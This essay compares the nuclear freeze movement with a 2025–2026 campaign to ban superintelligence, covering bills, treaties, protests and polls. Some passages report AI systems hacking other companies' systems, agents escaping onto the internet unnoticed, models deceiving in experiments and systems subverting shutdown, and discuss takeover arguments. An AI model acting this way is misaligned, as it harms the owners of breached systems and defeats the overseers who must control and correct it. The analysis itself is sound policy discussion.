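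Maar adds that much of the damage came from politicians who claimed to support a freeze, used its popularity to win elections, and then accepted weaker texts. He also thinks missile defense let Reagan take over the movement's moral appeal.

The memos are good evidence of what officials intended, but weaker evidence that their strategy worked. Broomfield's substitute clearly changed the result in August 1982, but by March 1983 the House was rejecting similar amendments. Cortright puts public approval of a freeze at 70 percent or more as the 1984 election approached, two years after Reagan began offering his own reductions, so most people apparently liked both the freeze and the reductions. The House also voted directly on whether to delay the Pershing II, and rejected the delay.

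The historian Bradford Martin argues in *Calling to Halt* that the lack of a militant wing made the campaign easier to co-opt and gave officials less reason to make real concessions. According to Cortright, police arrested more than 13,000 people in protests at the Nevada test site between 1985 and 1988. Congress still did not suspend American tests until 1992, so militancy does not seem to have been enough. This is only a partial test of Martin's argument and does not refute it, because the arrests came after the freeze had passed its peak.

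### A vote that cost nothing

Cortright describes how the freeze resolution grew from 16 lines to 152 in fifteen months. Representative Leon Panetta, a California Democrat, told his colleagues that a hawk or a dove could "interpret anything you want in this resolution". If he was right, voting for it committed members to almost nothing. The House voted for MX missile money later that month, and Maar concludes from this that its commitment to the freeze was more rhetorical than meaningful.

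*Congress and the nuclear freeze* (Waller, 1987) is an insider's history by a former aide to Edward Markey, with a foreword by Edward Kennedy. Those connections make it a good source on what the sponsors were trying to do, but not a neutral one on whether they conceded too much.

Supporting the freeze could be politically risky for a Republican who needed Reagan's help or a Democrat from a district with a large military base. The White House campaigned hard against both the House resolution and the Senate text, which was just as undemanding. If voting for the freeze had carried no risk, nearly every member should have done so, but more than a third of the House voted no and most senators voted to table the Senate text.

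Voting for the freeze resolution was probably politically easier for members than voting for a binding measure would have been. That is true of almost any resolution, so it helps explain why so little became law only if the vote made a binding one less likely. The vote may have relieved some of the pressure on members by letting them tell constituents they had supported a freeze. But activists were not satisfied, and within seven months the campaign had decided to ask for funding restrictions.

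Cortright thinks House passage helped the movement on balance. He points out that the fights over the freeze and the MX produced the Monday Lobby Group, a weekly meeting of peace organizations that coordinated pressure on Congress for years afterwards. He directed SANE, one of the main groups involved, so he has firsthand knowledge but also a stake in the answer. Still, it is hard to find anyone in the record who would have voted for a binding freeze if the symbolic one had not been available.

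### Support that seldom decided votes

J. Michael Hogan, a scholar of rhetoric, argued in *The Nuclear Freeze Campaign* (1994) that the movement's support was much shallower than the polls suggested. The 1982 elections are consistent with this, since opposing a freeze seems to have done candidates little harm.

The fight over the MX shows what more intense support could do. According to Cortright, lobbyists against the missile got access to members by showing that they could produce hundreds or even thousands of registered voters from a member's district at short notice. Lobbyists from the Pentagon and its contractors far outnumbered them, and the missile's opponents lost many of the votes, but they came close often enough to force a compromise.

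Support for the freeze in referendums did not necessarily become pressure on Congress, because advertisements can persuade people to vote yes without making them more likely to call their representatives later. Maar reports that California's referendum campaign spent about $2 million on advertisements. One activist complained that this money had not built networks that could "generate 100 letters at a moment's notice".

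Opponents of the MX missile may have won as much as they did because almost nobody liked the plan for basing it. Few incumbents lost elections because they opposed a freeze, but nobody can tell how many changed their votes in time to avoid defeat.

These explanations assume that members who opposed a freeze were defying their voters. Many thought it was bad policy, and much of the public shared their worry about a Soviet lead. They needed no substitute or symbolic vote to explain their opposition, and more pressure might not have changed their votes.

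### The loss of 1984

*Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations* (Kleidman, 1994) compares the freeze campaign with the 1957–1963 test ban campaign and a 1930s effort to keep the United States out of war. Kleidman used the organizations' records, interviews and his own experience as a freeze activist. All three campaigns started fast, had early success, ran into political and organizational trouble and declined quickly. The freeze organization lost staff, chapters and volunteers after the 1983 House vote and Reagan's reelection.

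Kleidman reports that Meyer and the freeze activist Pam Solo both criticized the national staff for not leading firmly enough after the setbacks of 1983 and 1984, and for in effect handing the campaign to politicians. The volunteers then had less to do. In *Coalitions and Political Movements* (Rochon and Meyer 1997), political scientists, sociologists and communications scholars study the freeze as a coalition that formed and then broke up.

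Meyer's more recent account is less critical of the staff. He argues that people stop marching when the government seems able to manage the danger again, even if the danger remains. A simple demand holds a broad coalition together only while the demand feels urgent. The movement had helped to change Reagan's tone, but when he began to talk about compromise in 1984, its demand felt less urgent and the movement became harder to sustain.

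In *Peace Protest and Policy* (1993), Meyer used news coverage to date the waves of antinuclear protest since the war and compared them with changes in government policy. Its companion, *Protest Cycles and Political Process* (1993), uses histories of the movements to argue that political conditions explain when protest spreads beyond small groups. Both methods are sensible for studying a long period, but news coverage also reflects what interests editors, so activists who spend their days lobbying a subcommittee may appear inactive.

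The 1984 election defeat came too late to explain why so little became law. By then, the Senate had already tabled the freeze twice and the House had rejected the Pershing II delay. The MX cap and the ban on anti-satellite tests both came a year after the election.

Cortright adds that SANE, the Council for a Livable World and similar groups reached their largest memberships around 1986. In three months of 1985, they collected more than a million signatures for a halt to nuclear testing. This does not contradict Kleidman, who counted the freeze organization's own chapters and staff, because some of the activism moved to other groups.

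The movement's decline may have mattered later. When House leaders gave up their limits on nuclear testing in October 1986, they did not have to worry about another protest like the one in Central Park. A bigger movement might have made them hold out, though it would not have changed the Senate's position.

### The 1963 test ban

The test ban campaign got a treaty, although it was much smaller than the freeze campaign. Kleidman counts 175 local chapters of SANE, with an estimated 4,000 to 7,000 active volunteers, and 1,800 chapters of the freeze campaign, with 45,000 to 72,000. He calculated the volunteer figures from the number of chapters, so they are rough, but the freeze campaign was about ten times larger.

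The test ban movement also had a president who wanted a treaty. In June 1963 John F. Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and said the United States would not test in the atmosphere if others refrained. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the text the next month, and the Senate approved it 80 to 19 in September. Early letters to Congress reportedly ran heavily against the treaty, and Kennedy worked with a citizens' committee to build support. Knopf found that activists could give this kind of help.

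Other things favored the treaty. Fallout was already contaminating children's milk. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous autumn. Explosions in the air were much easier to detect from a distance than work inside a weapons factory.

The treaty did less than activists had demanded. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater but allowed them underground. (Meyer incorrectly writes that it allowed underwater tests.) He notes that the number of tests rose afterward, and cites the Swedish diplomat Alva Myrdal's argument that arms control had protected the arms race. SANE shrank sharply after the treaty was signed.

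Kennedy, like Reagan, offered a movement less than it wanted, but Kennedy's offer became binding law. A smaller measure can weaken a movement and still give it part of what it wanted. The difference in 1963 was that the American and Soviet governments both wanted an agreement.

Kennedy's willingness was not pure luck. Knopf found that Eisenhower had preferred other proposals but came to prioritize a test ban because of protest at home and abroad. A ban was already the main subject of arms talks when Kennedy took office, so protest had helped to create the conditions in which a willing president could act.

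### Western Europe, 1981 to 1983

The European campaigners against the new American missiles had an advantage over Forsberg because a government that had agreed to take the missiles could also refuse them without a treaty. Hundreds of thousands of them marched in Bonn in October 1981 and in several capitals two years later.

The missiles arrived anyway, after Helmut Kohl and Margaret Thatcher, who both supported deployment, won elections in 1983. Britain's Labour Party, which had promised to keep the missiles out, lost badly. That November the West German parliament approved deployment by 286 votes to 226, and the first Pershing IIs arrived within days.

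Neither a lack of energy among protesters nor the need for a treaty can explain why the missiles came. Some of the largest demonstrations took place only a few weeks before they arrived. It seems more likely that, as in the United States, broad opposition did not decide elections, and that governments thought the missiles were necessary. The Dutch government, whose majority was divided on the issue, put off its decision until November 1985, and the missiles meant for the Netherlands never came.

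The INF Treaty banned the missiles four years after deployment began. Cortright recalls speaking at a German Green Party conference in 1987, where the activists were glum because they had failed to stop the missiles in 1983. He told them to claim the treaty as their own. Whether they deserved credit for it depends on how much belongs to Gorbachev, but the episode shows that a comparison ending in 1983 can give a different result from one ending in 1987.

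### New Zealand's nuclear-free law

New Zealand's parliament has one chamber, and in 1984 the governing National Party had a majority of one. That June an opposition bill to make the country nuclear-free failed by one vote, even though two government members supported it. One of them, Marilyn Waring, then withdrew her guaranteed support for the government, and Prime Minister Robert Muldoon called an early election.

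The Labour Party, led by David Lange, promised to keep nuclear weapons and nuclear-powered ships out of New Zealand, and won. The economy contributed a good deal to its victory. But two smaller parties also opposed visits by nuclear-armed ships, and the three together took more than 60 percent of the vote.

Lange's government turned away an American destroyer in early 1985 because Washington would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. In 1986 the United States suspended its defense commitments to New Zealand. Parliament passed the nuclear-free law the following June. It forbids anyone to make, acquire or station nuclear weapons in the country, allows foreign warships in only if the prime minister is satisfied that they carry none, and bars nuclear-powered ships altogether. Breaking the weapons ban is punishable by up to ten years in prison.

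The law came slowly. A paper listed by civilresistance.info, a bibliography on protest, traces the antinuclear campaigns behind the South Pacific's 1985 nuclear-free-zone treaty back about 25 years. Many New Zealand towns had also declared themselves nuclear-free, though their declarations had no more legal force than an American freeze resolution. New Zealand still passed a binding law after these symbolic votes.

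But New Zealand owned no nuclear weapons, so the remedy was much smaller and its parliament could enact all of it. The country had to risk an alliance, but it did not have to give up an arsenal or check what Moscow was doing.

### Comparing the cases

The table sets the explanations beside the four cases.

| Condition | American freeze, 1982–84 | Test ban, 1963 | Western Europe, 1981–83 | New Zealand, 1984–87 |
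|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed a foreign government's agreement | Yes | Yes | Not to refuse the missiles | No |
| Government in power wanted the measure | No | Yes | Mostly no | Yes |
| Officials offered something milder | Yes | Yes, and it was binding | Yes, the zero option | Not successfully |
| Symbolic votes were available | Yes | Few | Yes, in some towns | Yes, in many towns |
| The issue decided elections | Rarely | No clear sign | Rarely | It helped in 1984 |
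| The movement faded before the decision | No | No | No | No |
| Binding result | None | Treaty | None by 1983 | Statute |

The factor that best matches the results is whether the government in power wanted the measure. The treaty explanation is still partly right, because a freeze needed Moscow's agreement. But so did the 1963 test ban, which the movement won. The bigger difference between the two cases was that the president opposed the freeze.

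Weak electoral pressure and sincere disagreement explain more of what happened inside Congress. They account for its refusal to restrict money for weapons, which it could have done without Soviet agreement. Substitutes and symbolic votes gave members a comfortable way to act on those motives. Both help explain why the House passed the text it did in 1983, but a vague resolution would not have protected a member for long if he feared losing his seat over the Pershing II. The loss of energy after 1984 explains the least, because the important refusals had already happened.

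These conclusions are tentative because there are more explanations than cases, and the conditions tend to occur together. New Zealand had a single-chamber parliament, a sympathetic governing party, no nuclear weapons of its own and an issue that helped in an election. Nobody can tell from one country which of these were necessary. The cases are also not independent, since American and European activists were protesting at the same time, against the same president, and learned from one another.

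Single events also make the explanations hard to test. The Senate tabled the freeze in 1983, two months after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Maar thinks the attack hurt the freeze by deepening distrust of Moscow. Without it, the vote might have been closer, and analysts might now be explaining how the campaign nearly succeeded.

Statistics can help with small numbers of cases, but only for questions that come up often enough. Knopf could test whether protest made American governments more willing to seek strategic arms talks because they faced that decision repeatedly over decades of the Cold War. Congress voted on a freeze over too short a period for a similar test.

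Many of the people who know the campaign best also took part in it. Kleidman worked for it at the local, state and national levels. Knopf organized students and later helped campaign against the MX as an intern. Participants know things that are not in the files, and they also have reasons to believe that the movement mattered. Some are hard on its leaders, but their criticism can be hopeful, since it implies that the movement could have won with better decisions.

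A stronger test would use the fact that some House members' districts voted on a freeze in 1982 and others did not. It would compare members with similar records before that November to see whether those whose voters had approved a freeze became more likely to oppose the MX or the Pershing II. The comparison would still be imperfect because activists had chosen many of the places where the question appeared on the ballot, and they tended to choose places where they were already strong.

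## The campaign to ban superintelligence by December 2026

Organizers who cite the nuclear freeze as their model are campaigning against superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across cognitive tasks. Their cause has a bestselling book, a draft treaty, a public statement with an unusual list of signers and, since September 2026, a bill in Congress. The proposals differ in what they would prohibit and for how long, and much of the public anger about AI concerns other issues.

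### The book and the draft treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. MIRI spent most of its history on technical work to make very capable AI safe, and now mainly tries to persuade governments to stop companies from building such AI.

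Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well on chosen tasks, rather than writing its behavior line by line. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this gives developers no reliable control over what the model ends up pursuing. They compare training to evolution, which favored people who liked sweet food because sugar supplies energy. Those people's descendants then invented sweeteners that supply almost none. A model might likewise pursue goals that matched its developers' aims only during training.

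A system far more capable than people would then achieve its goals, and it could kill people without hating them, by using up the energy, land and materials they need to live. Engineers usually learn from failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody would survive the first serious failure with superintelligence.

Some critics who also worry about an AI takeover, such as the philosopher William MacAskill, find the book far too confident. They argue that if AI improves gradually, developers can study what goes wrong in weaker models and use those models to help check stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a method can work on every system too weak to take over and still fail on the first one strong enough. Experiments on weaker models cannot fully settle the dispute because it is about whether those models are a good guide to stronger ones.

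Someone can think the book is overconfident and still want a ban. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that looks for flaws in its safety methods, wrote in September 2026 that he thought the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10 percent. *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a protest page from the new advocacy group Irreplaceable, quotes his remark.

The book asks governments to supervise the specialized chips that companies use to train AI, and suggests that nobody should own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. It accepts that governments might, as a last resort, have to destroy a data center in a country that refused to comply. In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty with more detail. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would:

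- ban training that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and monitor training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24;
- move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into facilities that inspectors can monitor;
- restrict research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the other limits harder to check.

Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations by outside estimates, about twenty times the proposed limit, so the treaty would stop far more than superintelligence. Its drafters chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous system would need, and because counting chips is easier than judging intentions. But better methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability, which weakens the limit. The treaty therefore also restricts research, which inspectors would find much harder to monitor than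 a building full of chips.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, released a much shorter demand, the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. It defines superintelligence as systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

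More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of 2025. Signing online takes a minute, so the range of signers is more interesting than the number. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

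Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, called the statement too vague to turn into policy. He also argued that meeting its conditions would require someone to do the research showing superintelligence to be safe, and that if only an international body could do it, that body would hold a dangerous monopoly. Supporters can answer that much safety research does not require building superintelligence. But the statement does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how public support would be measured.

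In March 2026 a similarly mixed group endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a broader call to keep humans in charge of AI. Its backers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America, and Pause AI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful models.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He and Casar unveiled the legislation on September 23.

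Sanders and Casar relied heavily on recent accidents to make their case for the bill. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, lists cases in which AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had hacked into other companies' systems. It also describes more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI that found a way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and says the company took nearly two weeks to discover this. These incidents involved existing systems, so they support the bill's pause and safety rules more directly than its permanent ban.

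The ban would apply to every person and organization. According to Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary, an AI system counts as superintelligence if it meets either of two tests:

1. It shows, or someone could easily modify it to show, abilities that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks.
2. It is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the United States government.

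The first test is much easier to meet than the Statement's definition. A system would only have to match human performance, not outperform everyone, and only across "a broad range" of tasks. Most people in the field would call such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI), a step below superintelligence. Axios reported that on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If it did qualify, the first test, read strictly, would have banned Astra on release, along with any other model that someone could easily modify to perform as well.

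This may be what the sponsors want. But the summary gives no benchmark or amount of computing that a company could use to determine whether it had crossed the threshold, and a prison sentence could depend on that. The second test is closer to the actual worry, but it would be hard to apply, since nobody can safely run an experiment to see whether a system can overthrow a government.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. These characteristics are easier to test for than superintelligence, but they also cover systems well short of it. Researchers have caught models being deceptive in experiments since at least 2024. The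 sponsors' documents are less clear about what would happen to a model with such an ability. Their September 3 announcement includes systems that can subvert shutdown commands in the ban, while under their summary a new agency would supervise the removal of that ability.

That agency would be a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence with an expert advisory board. It would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their development and use. If a company built a superintelligence anyway, the department would supervise the system's destruction.

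Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would pause the development of advanced AI until the department was running and had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Casar told reporters that the pause would not cover all AI, and that he was excited about AI's potential for medicine.

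The summary gives the pause no fixed end date, so its length would depend on how fast the department worked. The president would nominate the department's head, and a head who disliked the pause could end it early by approving weak rules, unless the law specified what the rules had to contain.

An individual who violated the ban or the pause, or tried to, could get up to 20 years in prison. An organization would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company. The sponsors compare these punishments to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

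The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies, and use tools such as export controls to stop anyone from building it. The new department would have to work with the State Department on these efforts. Congress cannot guarantee that other governments will sign an agreement, but the domestic ban and the pause would take effect whether or not they do.

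Unlike the Statement, this is a proposal for binding law. Its prospects are poor. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, noted that the Republican-controlled Congress had struggled to agree even on much milder rules for AI. The bill did not yet have a number when its sponsors unveiled it. They were still promoting it after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), published on December 1. Any bill that has not passed expires when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so Sanders and Casar will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs in the new one.

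### Objections, including from people who share the worry

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that also wants Congress to confront the risks of superintelligence, did not endorse the bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but "a more measured approach" was needed. Three weeks earlier he had called for Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal to end the race between their countries.

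Others object to a mandatory American pause without such a deal because they worry that Chinese companies would catch up while American ones stopped. Casar acknowledged that some of these objectors work in the technology industry. The risk depends on how long the pause lasts and how large the American lead is. A country that is well ahead can stop for a while without losing its lead, but it would eventually lose it under a permanent ban that other countries did not join.

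Some people who want limits on AI think a ban on superintelligence would be too imprecise to enforce. They would rather ban specific dangerous abilities, or halt development at its present level, which is at least a known reference point. The bill's list of precursor characteristics partly addresses this criticism, but also makes the ban much broader than its name suggests.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, a weaker alternative from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would rely on voluntary guidelines, as the progressive news site Common Dreams pointed out. Casar argues that companies in other industries do not get to set safety limits according to their own tolerance for risk. Several AI companies have offered to limit themselves, but some of their employees want the government to do it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer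 at Google DeepMind, gave statements supporting the bill. Scholz, who said he was not speaking for his employer, called an "existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the current path.

Donald Trump takes the opposite view. At the United Nations the day before Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill, he said again that he opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He described AI as a race that would be decided by "whoever wins superintelligence", and said that the United States was leading China "by a lot". If he is right about the lead, the United States has more room for a temporary pause than his talk of a race implies.

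Trump also announced that he would call AI in general "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake. If others adopt this usage, voters may mistake a ban on superintelligence for a ban on all AI.

Trump's administration has taken some steps to address the risks. A federal group called the Super Intelligence Force first met in October and commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The group also told Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, to set up a way to report incidents. Neither step limits what companies may build. Trump can veto legislation until January 2029, and nothing he has said suggests he would sign a ban.

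Some of his allies disagree with him. Bannon, who signed the Statement, also attended a Washington conference on AI in September where Sanders spoke. Fortune's *"It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'"* (2026) observed that the issue has disrupted political alliances in Washington and among voters.

### The walkout and the plan for 2030

Protests against advanced AI have so far been small. In June 2025 about 60 people demonstrated with Pause AI outside Google DeepMind's London office, and that September a few activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and DeepMind.

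Irreplaceable hopes to organize something much larger. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions founded the group in August 2026. It called a national walkout for October 20 under the slogan "Freeze AI Now", and by then its web page listed 22 partner organizations. A few, such as Stop the AI Race, work mainly on AI. Many more are established progressive groups with other priorities, including the Sunrise Movement, the Women's March, National Nurses United, and Food & Water Watch.

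KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported that activists rallied in 50 cities and college campuses, and counted about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. If every site had drawn that many, the national total would have been around 1,200. The true figure could be much higher, because it is harder to gather a crowd at an office on a Tuesday than on a campus. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) described the planned protest as a mass walkout. The number of sites is better evidence of the reach of the organizers' network than of its turnout.

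The walkout's demand was also closer to the Sanders-Casar pause than to a ban on superintelligence. Protesters wanted to stop AI development so that Congress and the public could set rules. Their signs in San Francisco read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* proposes to turn existing anger over data centers, electric bills, layoffs and AI's effects on children into political power. The group would build up its membership in 2026, then unite unions, parents, teachers and religious leaders behind a shared federal agenda in 2027. In 2028 it would press every candidate to endorse "a say, a stake, and a slowdown". It would then push the next president and Congress to act in their first hundred days, so that binding regulations are law by January 1, 2030.

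The plan's date makes sense politically, because Trump will have left office by then. But it is late for anyone who thinks companies might build a superintelligence within a few years. The plan promises a "legal wall" against AI that puts humans and the planet at risk, but it never uses the word "superintelligence". It calls on candidates to endorse a slowdown, which could mean many things short of a ban.

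### Candidates and polls

Supporters of a ban also want to make it an election issue. Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives in Congress see a ban as a priority for Democrats who may run for president in 2028. Two weeks after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, the group Guardrails Action warned politicians to expect "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation, according to Gold (2026) in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*.

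Campaign funding looked less one-sided in 2026 than campaigners had feared. Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes AI regulation, had started in 2025 with more than $100 million, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Brockman. Hashim and Irwin reported in mid-October that it had received no new donations in the previous quarter, while committees favoring AI safety had become a major source of campaign funds. But candidates can take money from the safety committees and support safety testing without supporting a ban.

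Opinion polls need the same caution. In a fall 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, 64 percent said superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent favored the fast, lightly regulated development then under way. The 64 percent includes both people who want to wait and people who want a permanent ban, so it is better evidence of support for the Statement than for the Sanders-Casar bill. The Institute was also campaigning for the Statement when it published the survey.

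Gallup and a think tank that studies technological competition found in 2025 that 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. In the same survey, 79 percent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so many people must have given both answers. They could have both the rules and the lead if other countries accepted similar rules. An American ban without an international agreement would force them to choose, and neither question shows which they would prefer.

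### The separate fight over data centers

Many more Americans have had a chance to vote on data centers, the buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI. On November 3, 2026, at least 44 municipalities in ten states had measures on the ballot, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026). Some of the measures proposed bans or moratoriums, and others proposed limits on energy and water use.

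Even 44 victories would be weak evidence of support for banning superintelligence. A town can refuse a building permit, but the company can build somewhere else. A voter who loves AI may still object to noise or a higher electric bill, while one who fears superintelligence may want the construction jobs. Fortune cited a recent poll in which Americans had become more worried over the past year about AI's effect on the environment, but people can worry about that without having any opinion on whether AI could escape human control.

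Sanders has connected the two issues. In March 2026, six months before the superintelligence bill, he introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, 2026). In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), he and his House partner, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, argued for it partly by quoting AI executives who had said they would like to slow down. A national moratorium would slow the training of larger models by limiting computing power, but companies could keep using their existing data centers, including to develop better training methods.

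| Proposal | What it would stop | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs and some research | Until development can proceed safely |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Until there is scientific consensus and public support |
| Sanders-Casar ban | Superintelligence and systems with precursor abilities | Permanently |
| Sanders-Casar pause | Development of advanced AI | Until a new department has rules in place |
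| "Freeze AI Now" | AI development | Until the public and Congress set rules |
| Sanders's data center bill | Construction of new data centers | Until Congress passes an AI safety law |
| Local ballot measures | Some data centers, or their use of energy and water | Depends on the measure |

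## What the freeze does and does not predict for a superintelligence ban

In The Nation, Lovely argues that people who want to stop the AI companies don't need to invent a new kind of movement, because Forsberg already designed one. Forsberg's simple, two-sided demand united retired admirals, Hollywood celebrities, labor unions and budget hawks, who agreed on little else. Lovely follows Maar in counting religious groups, above all the Catholic bishops, as the most important backers.

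The group Irreplaceable went further on the page for its October walkout, writing that a million people filled Central Park in 1982 and that "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink." That leaves out the five years between the rally and the INF Treaty, when the Senate tabled the freeze twice and the Soviet Union got a new leader.

Lovely is right that a short, agreeable demand helped the freeze win support. That demand helped less in Congress, where it let dozens of members vote for a freeze and then for the MX missile.

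The AI campaign has also dropped the part of Forsberg's proposal that she thought essential, a halt that bound both sides. "Freeze AI Now" calls for Congress and the American public to set rules, and the Sanders-Casar bill would take effect whether or not China stopped too. MIRI's draft treaty is closer to Forsberg's idea. A campaign for it would share the main strength of her proposal but also its main problem, which is that Congress cannot enact an agreement with another government.

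### Krauthammer's objections, applied to AI

Rothman (2026) thinks the campaigners are wrong to model themselves on the freeze. In his National Review article *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, he calls them the most dogmatic opponents of AI and repeats the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict that the freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

Krauthammer's reasons, as Partisan Review (1986) summarized them, were that a freeze would weaken deterrence, delay arms control and throw away the leverage that might bring real reductions. In a 2004 column quoted in the National Center for Public Policy Research's *Krauthammer* (2004), he wrote that "the key to peace was never arms control". He cared instead about the power and intentions of whoever held the weapons.

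His point about leverage has the best evidence. Moscow gave up its intermediate-range missiles only after American ones had arrived in Europe, though Gorbachev's wishes probably mattered at least as much. For AI, the same reasoning would mean building first and bargaining afterwards. That can work with missiles because governments can dismantle them once they reach an agreement. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody could dismantle a superintelligence that had escaped control, so it would be useless as a bargaining chip.

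Krauthammer's point about intentions has a similar weakness. Americans worried less about British missiles than Soviet ones because of who owned them, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be equally deadly no matter who builds it.

If they are wrong about control, though, Krauthammer's objections apply in full. A superintelligence that obeyed its owner would be an enormous source of power, so a government that stopped first would be giving something up. Whether a ban is strategically empty therefore depends mostly on a technical question about AI, which the events of 1983 cannot settle.

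The United States also has some leverage that doesn't require building superintelligence. It restricts advanced chips that Chinese companies want, and it could offer easier access in return for inspections. The trade would be awkward, since the chips speed up AI development.

### Banning something nobody has built

Another objection to the comparison is that governments agreed to limit nuclear weapons after everyone had seen what they did. The first treaty restricting nuclear tests came eighteen years after Hiroshima. A ban on superintelligence would have to come before anyone builds it because, according to the campaigners, there might be no chance to act after the first real demonstration of what it can do.

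This makes the danger harder to explain. Anyone can understand what a bomb does to a city, but the case against superintelligence takes several steps, and a skeptic can reject any of them. It also changes what countries and companies would give up under a ban. Past a certain point, a bigger bomb added little to a country's power, and by the early 1980s both superpowers were replacing their largest warheads with smaller ones. With AI, there is no obvious point at which a company or government would decide that its system was intelligent enough.

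The objection is a good one, but it overstates how much anyone had seen in 1982. Nobody had seen a full-scale nuclear war, and Schell's readers feared an event that had existed only in official studies. Governments have also restricted technologies before any disaster. A 1967 treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit before either superpower had stationed one there, and a 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in war. European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops for several years from 1999, although nobody had shown that those already on sale were making people ill.

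These bans required governments to give up little, however. Armies had other ways to attack, and European farmers could go on planting what they had planted before. The hydrogen bomb is a closer match for superintelligence. In October 1949 a committee of scientists advising the Atomic Energy Commission recommended against developing it. Three months later President Truman ordered the work to continue, because the Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb and he did not want to be second. Governments seem able to give up an unbuilt weapon when they don't much want it, but Trump clearly wants superintelligence and talks of a race to win it.

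Campaigners do have some evidence. Sanders cited break-ins by AI systems at other companies to argue for his bill, and a worse accident would strengthen his case. But the record of the 1960s and 1980s suggests that a shock can push policy either way. The Cuban missile crisis helped bring about the test ban, while the shooting down of the Korean airliner probably cost the freeze some support in the Senate. After an AI disaster, Congress might restrict companies if Americans blamed a careless one, or fund faster AI development if they blamed China.

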